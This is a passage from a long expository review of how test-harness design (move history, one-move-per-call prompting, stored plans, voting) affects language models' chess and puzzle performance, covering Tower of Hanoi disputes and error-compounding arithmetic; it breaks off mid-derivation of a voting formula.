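The earlier moves in these experiments were in UCI format, which may have understated how much those moves help. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose better moves with a PGN than with a UCI list when the prompt did not list the legal moves. The PGN also raised the share of legal moves from 68.4% to 75.4%, while the UCI list raised it to 70.2%.

When the prompt listed the legal moves, the notation hardly mattered. The share of top-three moves rose from 25.0% to 29.0% with the UCI list and to 28.7% with the PGN.

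Liu and colleagues summarise these results as a fluctuation of 1% to 5% and conclude that history does not significantly affect performance. This fits most of their results, but the gains from the PGN were larger when the prompt did not list the legal moves, at six points for top-three moves and seven for legal moves. The PGN may help both because it is familiar from training and because it names the piece that moved.

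#### Draws by repetition

Liu and colleagues think move history helps models mainly by letting them avoid draws by repetition, but it does not always prevent them. Given the FEN, the latest ten moves and the list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 still drew 16 of 182 games by fivefold repetition. In Blindfold mode, where the conversation contained every earlier move but no board, it drew 18 of 60 games that way.

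The opponents differed between the two modes, so the comparison is rough, but it does show that a model can have a complete record of the game and still repeat itself. A list of moves doesn't directly show which positions have already occurred. A harness could instead state how many times the current position has occurred, which would give the model the one fact it needs without the rest of the history.

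#### Training with and without the history

A model might learn to use the history if it were trained with it. Hwang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B positions from chess puzzles and rewarded each move according to the chance of winning it gave, as estimated by Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. They trained one version of each model on FENs, another on PGNs and a third on both, and all three performed about equally well. In the main experiments, which used FENs, accuracy on new puzzles levelled off at 25% to 30%.

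These models may not have been using the board at all, so this is only weak evidence that it makes no difference whether a model gets the board, the history or both. The models they started from had scored zero at updating a FEN, and they learned nothing useful when the prompt did not list the legal moves.

The list also contained hints, because it used standard chess notation, which marks check with "+" and checkmate with "#". In one example, a smaller model wrote that the black king was "in the center square", when it was in the corner. The model then chose Qg7#, the only move on the list marked as checkmate.

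The models did much worse when Hwang and colleagues switched to UCI notation, which has no such marks. The researchers suspect that the models had seen less UCI notation in training, but the missing marks may be another reason. If the models were choosing largely from the list, it would hardly matter whether the rest of the prompt contained a FEN or a PGN.

### Models that continue game records

Some models play well when the prompt contains the whole game but badly when the earlier moves are poor or are written in an unfamiliar format. Most of these models choose a move by continuing the game as text.

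In 2023 the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model designed to follow single instructions instead of holding a conversation, could play chess from a PGN. Liu and colleagues describe its play as based more on memorised patterns than on reasoning. The blogger Dynomight, in *Something Weird Is Happening with LLMs and Chess* (2024), found that the same model played far better than a range of other models, including newer chat models. In a follow-up, Dynomight found that chat models played much better when told to write out the whole game so far before adding their move. Rewriting the game gives a model no new information, but it turns the task into continuing a game record. Kolasani and colleagues object that findings of this kind often rely on a few models and ideal prompts.

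#### Why the quality of earlier moves matters

A model trained on game records learns to predict what the players did next, whether or not it was a good move. Suppose *s* is the strength of the player whose turn it is. If the model predicts perfectly, and the player's choice depends only on the position and *s*, then

```
P(move | game so far) = sum over s of P(s | game so far) * P(move | position, s)
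```

The earlier moves affect the prediction because they are evidence about the player's strength, *s*. Suppose that strong players find the best move in a position 80% of the time and weak players find it 30% of the time. If the game so far makes it 90% likely that the player is strong, the model should give the best move a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%. If the earlier moves were so bad that the player is only 10% likely to be strong, the probability drops to 35%. The position is the same in both cases, and the model may understand it equally well.

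Adam Karvonen found direct evidence of this in 2024, in a small network he had trained on PGNs of Lichess games. From the network's internal activity, he could read off both the position on the board and an estimate of the players' skill. The network played much worse when a game began with a series of random moves. When he then changed its internal activity in the direction associated with high skill, it won up to 2.6 times as many games. The network could do better without any new information about the board, so at least part of the weak play was imitation of weak players.

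Work on similar networks shows that their strength depends on the games they learn from. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) started from four such networks. Three had learned only from players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, while the fourth, Karvonen's, had no rating limit. The researchers trained copies of each network further on the games of individual grandmasters and had them play Stockfish at its lowest level. The copies did slightly better the higher the rating limit had been, and copies of Karvonen's network did best. All the grandmaster copies of his network also played better than the original.

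These results concern the training games, so they don't show how a network reacts to good or bad moves earlier in the same game. But they support the formula's assumption that such networks play like the people whose moves they learned to predict.

#### Does this explain the mixed results?

One possible explanation for these results is that the move history matters to a model that continues game records, because it indicates the players' strength and resembles the training text, but adds little for a model that reasons from a visible board. The evidence partly supports this. In LLM CHESS, the history didn't raise either reasoning model's score when the harness supplied the board and the legal moves. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, did better with a PGN than with the same moves in UCI format, which is consistent with the prompt's resemblance to the training text making a difference.

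The fall in blunders is harder to explain this way. Both o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini are reasoning models that could ask for the board, yet they blundered much less when they had the move history. They are unlikely to have taken the history as a sign of strong play, because half of its moves came from an opponent who moved at random. In Kolasani and colleagues' sample prompt, White moves the king out in front of its own pieces on the third move. If o4-mini had been imitating the standard of play in the history, it should have played worse. The model more likely used the earlier moves as information about the game, perhaps to check its reading of the board.

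One could separate these explanations by giving a model the same position with different histories. For example, these two games reach the same position:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6
1. e3 e6 2. e4 e5 3. Nf3 Nc6
```

In the second game, both players waste a move by advancing a pawn one square at a time. The two games' FENs differ only in the move number, and no position has occurred twice. More wasted moves would make the players look even weaker. If a model shown the board chose a worse next move after the clumsier history, it would be using the earlier moves as a guide to how well it should play. If it played equally well after either history but worse with no history, it would be using the earlier moves in some other way, as o4-mini seems to have done. Karvonen's random openings could not separate these cases as clearly, because they changed the position as well as the history.

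## Does asking for one move at a time still test planning?

Kolasani and colleagues defend memoryless play as a test of planning. They argue that a good move depends on what can happen afterwards, so a model that keeps finding good moves must be planning at every call. *SmartPlay* (2023), an early game benchmark for language models, likewise presents the Tower of Hanoi as a test of strategic thinking and planning.

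The opposing view is that a plan is a decision about several future moves, and that a test with one move per call never checks whether the model follows it. The model could drop its plan after every move, and the harness would not detect it.

The two sides mean different things by planning.

### Three meanings of planning

*Looking ahead* means working out, within one call, where a move leads before choosing it. *Keeping a plan* means choosing moves that fit a decision made in an earlier call. *Writing out a plan* means giving the whole sequence of moves in advance.

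A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi without looking ahead. Under the alternating rule, the smallest disc makes every other move, always in the same direction, and the moves in between are forced. The player only has to choose the correct direction at the start and keep to it. With eight discs, a player who chooses the direction again each time the smallest disc moves has to get it right 128 times.

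A player can score well on single moves without planning. Suppose a test takes positions from the shortest solution and tells the player the previous move. A player who never moves the same disc twice in a row, and chooses the smallest disc's direction at random, will get about 75% of the moves right. The same player has practically no chance of getting all 255 moves of the eight-disc solution right.

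A good move doesn't prove that the player looked ahead. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues plays at grandmaster level without searching through continuations. A language model may also produce a good move because its training data contained similar positions.

Keeping a plan matters most when lookahead is imperfect. A model that found a shortest solution at every call would get one move closer each time, even if it switched between equally short solutions. A model with imperfect lookahead might find a 20-move solution to a sliding puzzle and make the first move, then at the next call find a 21-move solution that begins by undoing that move. Either plan would have solved the puzzle, but after two moves the model would be back where it started.

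| Format | Looking ahead | Keeping a plan across calls | Writing out a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated-position test | Helps, if the position is hard enough | Not tested | Not tested |
| Memoryless play | Helps at every call | Impossible, except by finding the same plan again | Not tested |
| Play with history | Helps at every call | Possible, and easier if the prompt includes earlier reasoning | Not tested |
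| Whole-solution output | Helps before and during the answer | Not tested, as there is only one call | Required |

In whole-solution output, the model still has to follow its own plan, but everything it has written so far stays in view.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and asked for each solution in one response. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. A program then replayed the moves. A Tower of Hanoi solution counted if every move was legal and the discs ended up in the right place, even if it took more moves than necessary.

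Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, almost always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves. With eight discs or more, the models' success rates were close to zero, except that DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded 18.2% of the time at eight discs before failing at nine. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

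Shojaee and colleagues then put a recursive algorithm for the solution in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They regard this as further evidence of limited reasoning, since following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. But it also suggests that finding a plan was not the main difficulty. A model given the algorithm only has to keep track of the discs and write hundreds of moves without a mistake.

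*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading. Models had to write the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, again with an algorithm in the prompt. The disc labels were randomly shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell in the pattern that accumulating small random errors would produce. The paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

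#### Lawsen's reply

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued in reply that the test itself had caused the failures. The paper credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection concerned River Crossing, another of the four puzzles. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed these cases from a revised version of the paper. They also pointed out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

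Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. An early version of the reply assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which would use up the 64,000-token allowance at six or seven discs. Readers objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the limit to twelve or thirteen discs. At ten tokens per move, an eight-disc solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance.

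The corrected reply therefore argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Some answers may have failed for this reason. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. Stopping early would make an answer incomplete, but it would not introduce wrong moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The full solution has 32,767 moves, all tracked by the computer that runs the program. The models could evidently produce a complete plan in compact form, but the recursive program is a standard example in programming courses, so a model could write it from memory. The test shows that a model can give the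 solution as a program and still be unable to write it out move by move. It doesn't show that the model could plan a solution to an unfamiliar puzzle.

#### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because their answers are long, asking for shorter answers should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Each query showed the current arrangement of the discs and asked for a fixed number of moves, and a separate query continued from the resulting arrangement. In ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs upward.

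They conclude that output length cannot be the whole explanation. The result supports this but is weak evidence about planning, because the new format also made each call harder in one respect. A model writing out a whole solution starts with all the discs in one stack and can follow the standard algorithm from there. When it is called in the middle of the puzzle, the discs are scattered over three pegs, and it has to work out again, disc by disc, which way the smallest one should go.

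Ten trials is also a small number, so a model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate as high as about 25%. Shojaee and colleagues had tested different models, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the format.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model share a memory and take turns. Each copy had to infer the current arrangement from its partner's latest moves. This version began to struggle with only four discs. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely. The copies had more history than the single model but had to track the discs themselves, so either change could explain the worse result.

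Results were much better on River Crossing. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. This takes 197 crossings, but repeating a simple pattern is enough. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where solutions are shorter but few sequences of moves work. A long solution may need little planning, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle needs.

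#### Newer models

Later tests have repeated the whole-solution result with more models. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models, up to GPT-5, and left out any puzzle whose solution would not fit in a model's output. Most of the open models solved the Tower of Hanoi with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more. With seven discs, which take 127 moves to solve, reasoning models typically made their first mistake at step 89, compared with step 23 for other models.

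*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. As its title indicates, it still finds limits that depend on puzzle size. These tests all predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well solve puzzles with more discs.

The puzzle size at which a model fails also depends heavily on what the test harness supplies. Meyerson and colleagues got a much weaker model to solve a twenty-disc puzzle by including the rule and the previous move in every prompt.

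### One move per call, with the full history

The stepwise prompts of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left out the earlier moves. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 for one Hanoi move at a time and included all the earlier moves in each prompt. The models moved a disc through a tool call, a structured request that the test harness carried out, and could also write a justification. The harness blocked illegal moves and showed the new arrangement after every move.

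The models therefore had less to do than when they had to write out a whole solution. They didn't have to track the discs, and an illegal move could not ruin the solution. If keeping track of the position had been the main problem, they should have handled puzzles with more discs.

When models solved the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, their accuracy collapsed at fewer discs than when they wrote the whole solution in one response. They kept returning to earlier arrangements and often repeated what they had done there before, about 40% of the time with eight discs. They could have noticed this, because the prompt contained both the current arrangement and every earlier move. GPT-4.1 similarly drew chess games by repetition even though its prompt included the full list of moves.

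Output length can't explain the difference, because Su and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens in the whole-solution runs and no response reached the limit. They suggest that models may do better when asked for a whole solution because they can recite one memorised in training. Asking for one move at a time breaks up the familiar sequence. If so, the higher score for whole solutions would partly reflect memory rather than better planning.

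Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who moves at random. As the number of discs grew, the models' choices became less like either player's. They conclude that the models follow fixed patterns, which work for small puzzles but fail for large ones.

This comparison is hard to interpret because a player who visits a position only once leaves a single choice in the data. Even if the player chose at random, one choice looks nothing like an even spread over the legal moves. Larger puzzles have many more positions, so this effect could explain part of the growing difference from random play. The loops are more direct evidence of repetitive play.

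The study has two larger weaknesses. Su and colleagues didn't repeat their trials, so chance may have affected where each model collapsed. They also had no memoryless condition, in which the models would have seen the same arrangements without the earlier moves. The loops therefore have at least two possible explanations. The models may have copied earlier moves from the prompt, or they may have tended to choose the same move whenever the same arrangement came up, which would have caused loops even without the history. Adding a memoryless condition to the same harness would help distinguish these explanations.

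### When every available move is legal

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) used a much shorter puzzle, the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 grid with one empty space until the numbers are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves, but a player has to search for the shortest solution because, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, the 8-puzzle has no simple rule that gives it.

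In the first test, four models had to give whole solutions to 50 puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% with a plain prompt, 22% with worked examples and 30% with examples of a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in total, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Invalid moves were a common cause of failure.

An invalid move doesn't always mean a bad plan. In one of their examples, a model gave 18 moves, and the first seven led to this position:

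```
5 6 1
2 . 3
4 7 8
```

The eighth move on its list was tile 1, which is not next to the space. The harness returned the model to this position, reported the error and gave the length of the shortest solution from there, 12 moves. The model then gave a correct answer, which was tile 6 followed by the eleven moves that remained on its first list. The original plan was sound, but the model had left out one move when writing it down.

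Schepanowski and Ling gave models up to three further attempts of this kind, each starting from the last valid position. With the search examples and the hint about solution length, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Gemini reached 18% even when the harness presented the position as a new puzzle, without mentioning the earlier failure. Here the model commits to a whole sequence of moves and plans again only if that sequence fails.

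The final experiment removed the problem of invalid moves. The harness showed the model the board, the valid moves and the previous move, and prompted it for one move. It then updated the board and called the model again, up to 50 times. None of the four models solved any puzzles.

| Model | How most runs ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | Returned to an earlier position | 100% |
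| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Returned to an earlier position | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Returned to an earlier position | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reached the 50-move limit | 68% |

GPT-5-mini averaged about 47 valid moves per puzzle but ended only about six moves closer to the goal. Schepanowski and Ling measured the distance to the goal by adding up how many squares each tile was from its place. They conclude that the models plan poorly even when they no longer have to work out which moves are valid.

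Some of the failures may come from the test's treatment of loops. A run ended when the board returned to any earlier position, but the prompt contained only the last move. This was enough for the models to avoid undoing that move, and the instructions prohibited repeating moves. But a player who never undoes a move can still return to an earlier position after twelve or more moves, and the prompt would not show that the position had occurred before.

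GPT-5-Thinking solved none of the 50 puzzles when it gave one move at a time, though it had solved up to 15 when it wrote whole solutions. Chance can't explain a fall from 15, but it could explain a fall from the four that the model solved with the plain prompt. The model can search for a complete route and follow it when it writes a whole solution, but when it gives one move at a time it has to find a route again at every call, and the new route may begin by undoing the last move. Asking for just the next move may also lead the model to search less.

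These results suggest that asking for one move per call can make the test harder in some ways, even though the model no longer has to write out a long plan. A model that finds a solution only some of the time now has to find one on every call.

### Carrying a plan in the prompt

A model can keep a plan without a record of its earlier moves if the harness passes on the part of the plan still to be carried out. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, do this with a stack, a list in which new items go on top and the top item comes next.

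For the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, the stack starts with one instruction:

```
move 3 discs from peg 0 to peg 2
```

The model reads this and replaces it with three smaller ones:

```
move 2 discs from peg 0 to peg 1
move disc 3 from peg 0 to peg 2
move 2 discs from peg 1 to peg 2
```

In the next call, the model sees only the top line, which it replaces in the same way:

```
move disc 1 from peg 0 to peg 2
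move disc 2 from peg 0 to peg 1
move disc 1 from peg 2 to peg 1
move disc 3 from peg 0 to peg 2
move 2 discs from peg 1 to peg 2
```

The top four lines are now single moves, which come off the stack one by one. The last line then expands into the final three moves.

The prompt stays about the same length throughout, since it holds one instruction at a time. The stack also stays short, with at most 39 instructions for twenty discs, while a full record of the moves would grow to more than a million entries. The model can follow the plan without a record of its earlier moves, because the stack contains everything left to do.

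Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small models from scratch on individual instructions, and the stack version solved puzzles with up to twenty discs. In another version, the model writes the number of the instruction to read next. This version solved 92% of puzzles with one to fifteen discs when the test included instructions it had not seen in training. Most of the errors were in arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and these errors disappeared when the researchers handled the arithmetic separately.

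The results show that a model can carry out a very long plan in separate calls if something outside the model stores the plan. These models had learned the procedure, so we can't conclude that a general language model would come up with one. The line about the previous move in Meyerson and colleagues' prompts served a similar purpose to the stored plan, since it indicated which part of the alternating rule to apply next.

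In the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gives the model a stack of remaining instructions instead of the positions of the discs. This works as long as every step is correct. If a disc ended up on the wrong peg, the remaining instructions would no longer fit the puzzle, and the model could not tell from the prompt.

For another puzzle, Futuhi and Sturtevant put the position in each prompt. The player sorts a stack of pancakes by size, using only moves that flip some number of pancakes from the top. The procedure is to find the largest pancake that is out of place, bring it to the top and then flip it into position. The next step is always clear from the position, so the prompt needs no separate plan. The models solved over 99% of these puzzles. So whether one move per call makes it hard to keep a plan depends on how easily the player can work out the next step from the position.

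### Committing to several moves per call

A harness can also make a model keep to a plan by carrying out several of its moves before prompting it again. But the model can't react to anything unexpected in the meantime. In chess, it would need a reply ready for every move the opponent might make.

Robotics researchers face the same trade-off. Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations and see only the last one or two camera images. They usually work better if they carry out several actions before looking again. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that doing so mainly makes up for the robots' short memory. The human demonstrators remembered what they had been doing, but one or two images often don't show which stage of the task they had reached. A robot that chose again after every action would, for example, keep lining up a table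 leg without picking it up.

Most of the advantage of carrying out more actions at a time disappeared with a longer memory. In one experiment, a robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. With a memory of two images, it succeeded in 50% of trials when it carried out two actions at a time and in 75% when it carried out eight. With a memory of eight images, it succeeded in 90% of trials with two actions at a time and in 60% with eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but simulated tasks showed the same pattern.

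Memory mattered much less when the demonstrations came from a program whose actions depended only on what the robot could see. Robots that learned from enough of these demonstrations did best when they looked again after every action or nearly every action, even with two images of memory. A language model that learned from records of human games may be more like the robots that imitated people, because the players had plans that the position alone often doesn't show.

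## Why do models get further through long puzzles one step at a time?

Asking for one move per call has helped in some tests and hurt in others. It made GPT-5-Thinking worse at the 8-puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues used it to get the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini through a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million moves. Every Hanoi prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to apply it, whereas the model solving the 8-puzzle had to find a route again at every call.

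*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this second task "execution", meaning carrying out steps already decided. Models fail at long tasks even when they only have to execute them, and simple arithmetic explains much of this.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the length that it can complete with probability *s*, set the two equal:

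```
p^n = s,   so   n = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. When accuracy is this high, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model has to halve its error rate to handle one more disc. To have an even chance of solving twenty discs, it could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

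The formula also shows that a model's success rate can collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer, even if its accuracy per move stays the same. With 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve a five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, a seven-disc puzzle 28% and a nine-disc puzzle less than 1%. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported could therefore come partly from a small, steady error rate.

### When the formula fails

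The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model can't correct itself. These assumptions sometimes hold well enough. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that in long additions, some models' mistakes at a certain kind of carry fitted the formula, as if each such carry had the same independent chance of going wrong.

In other tasks, difficulty varies from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a model's errors concentrate on a few key tokens, and that the surrounding text makes most others easy to predict. Models also often correct themselves later in the same reply. If so, compounding an average error rate over every token would make long answers look less reliable than they are.

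Other results fall below the formula's prediction. In Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), *The Deterministic Horizon*, GPT-4o had to find operations that would turn one arrangement of items into another. It succeeded 78% of the time when the shortest solution had ten steps. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded 47% of the time at thirty steps and 29% at fifty. Its actual success rate was 34% at thirty steps and below 10% beyond fifty. Some of this decline may be because planning is harder when solutions are longer.

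*R-Horizon* (2025) found a similar gap when models had to solve several problems in one response. The more problems they were given, the further their accuracy fell below the product of their success rates on single problems, partly because they often stopped before answering all the problems.

Errors also tend to follow other errors. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on patients' medical questions, GPT-5 answered wrongly 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. The first error may have caused the second, or some conversations may be about harder subjects. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the earlier answers and keep the questions the same.

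### Errors in the history

In an experiment of this kind, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn the model got one word and had to add its value to a running total. If the first three words were "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct answers would be 88, 57 and −7. The task needed no planning, because each word determined what the model had to do.

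In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models without reasoning, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

Models had trouble mainly with keeping a running total. They were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or add two given numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look up each number.

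A mistake in a running total makes every later total wrong too, even if the model makes no further mistakes. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes one 64-step run of a similar task in which 19 steps went wrong because the model failed to supply a value it needed, another 26 because they depended on earlier wrong results, and none because of a new calculation error.

Sinha and colleagues therefore also checked whether each new total followed correctly from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell during a run, so the models were making new errors more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

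There were two possible causes. The prompt was getting longer, and it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that had a chosen error rate, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100:

- With no errors in the history, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the prompt. Small models did decline, but the largest ones, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect.
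- With more errors in a history of the same length, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models.

The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning. They think it arises because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. This may also be why Karvonen's chess network played worse after random opening moves.

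If earlier errors do harm, removing them should help. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the prompt, Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer, and shorter histories worked better. This works because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns, just as the current position is all it needs in the Tower of Hanoi. Asking models to check their earlier work was less reliable. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context windows.

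### Reasoning models

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 of this task when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers, and the harness removed that reasoning from the prompt after each turn. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than to continue the text. Having ordinary Gemma3 models work step by step did not give them the same protection from earlier errors.

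Reasoning also let models handle more steps in a single response. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores date from September 2025, and newer versions have since replaced all four models. GPT-5's score corresponds to roughly one error per 10,000 steps if its errors were independent and it corrected none of them.

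Later work shows that reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake in the prompt. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers to a problem in the prompt, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (limited to 2,048 reasoning tokens) to solve it. Performance fell by 38% on maths problems and 40% on coding.

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models in dialogues about videos, where new clues contradicted their earlier answers. Four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and the reasoning model o3, repeated the refuted answer 14.7% to 29.4% of the time. Telling a smaller model to ignore its earlier answers didn't improve its accuracy.

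In both tests, the prompt contained a wrong answer to the question the model was answering. In the running-sum task, each turn required a new total, so there was no earlier answer to copy. The Tower of Hanoi is usually like the running sum, because a correct solution never returns to the same position. But once a player returns to an earlier position, the history contains an answer to the current question. This may partly explain why models in Su and colleagues' test kept repeating earlier moves.

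### Keeping count through a long prompt

A long prompt may harm some parts of a task more than others. Serval (2026) tested this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. Each message contained a record with a short code, two numbers and a random token. The model had to write how many records it had received, repeat the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Each run had 400 records, and the model's own answers stayed in the prompt.

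Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs. The count was correct in all 8,000 answers. The chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Many late errors were new codes mistaken for duplicates.

Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, and rarely recovered once it had. A repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Errors in handling the current record hardly changed, at 0.58% of steps with the extra text and 0.77% without it, though the data can't rule out a modest effect. Listing the codes that the model had already seen helped it recognise duplicates more reliably, but also made it lose count in every run.

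Another experiment showed that the model took the count from its own earlier answers. Around step 100, Serval added ten to the number in one of those answers, and in all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number. When each later message also stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

The reminder worked even with irrelevant text before every record. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none of the runs with one. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, 19 runs failed. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those eight later lost it again.

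A game harness that shows the position before every move gives the same kind of reminder. The reminder is reliable because the harness calculates the position itself. Serval's results suggest that such reminders protect a model from errors in its own record of the game, although the results come from one small model and a very simple count.

### When the model needs its history

Removing the history can be disastrous if the prompt doesn't contain the current state. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. MD5 updates four numbers over 64 rounds. Other programs did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls to them in the right order, passing on the right numbers each time.

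On the main service the researchers used, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs ended without a code, although these included development runs that the researchers had stopped. The successful runs show that a model can carry exact information through nearly 200 steps, but not that it does so reliably.

When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt, its success rate collapsed. The model also failed, usually within the first 24 steps, when they moved the same text from its reasoning channel to its ordinary replies. In the running-sum task, by contrast, reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning, because their last answer contained the whole state.

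A harness can therefore safely remove the history only if it still gives the model the information it needs for the next step. For the Hanoi strategy, that information includes the previous move.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues' system puts these conditions in place. Each move in their twenty-disc puzzle goes through the following steps:

1. The harness writes a new prompt with the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position.
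2. The model returns its move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. A position with a missing or repeated disc also counts as the wrong format.
4. The harness repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning move and position go into the prompt for the next move.

With two discs, for example, the first winning answer would be:

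```
move = [1, 0, 1]
next_state = [[2], [1], []]
```

The model moves disc 1 from peg 0 to peg 1 and then lists the discs on each peg. It therefore updates the position itself, but only for one move at a time.

The harness discards badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, because bad formatting is often a sign of a confused response. It also discards very long responses for the same reason. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long response, the model misread which moves were legal and then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Long or badly formatted responses were rare, but discarding them also made it less common for the first two votes on the same move to both be wrong.

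#### How voting reduces errors

Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same. This is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split their votes. Voting continues until one answer leads by *k* votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* correct ones. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, whatever *w* is. The same factor therefore applies to the two sides' total chances of winning, so

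```
P(correct answer wins)    = 1 / (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)
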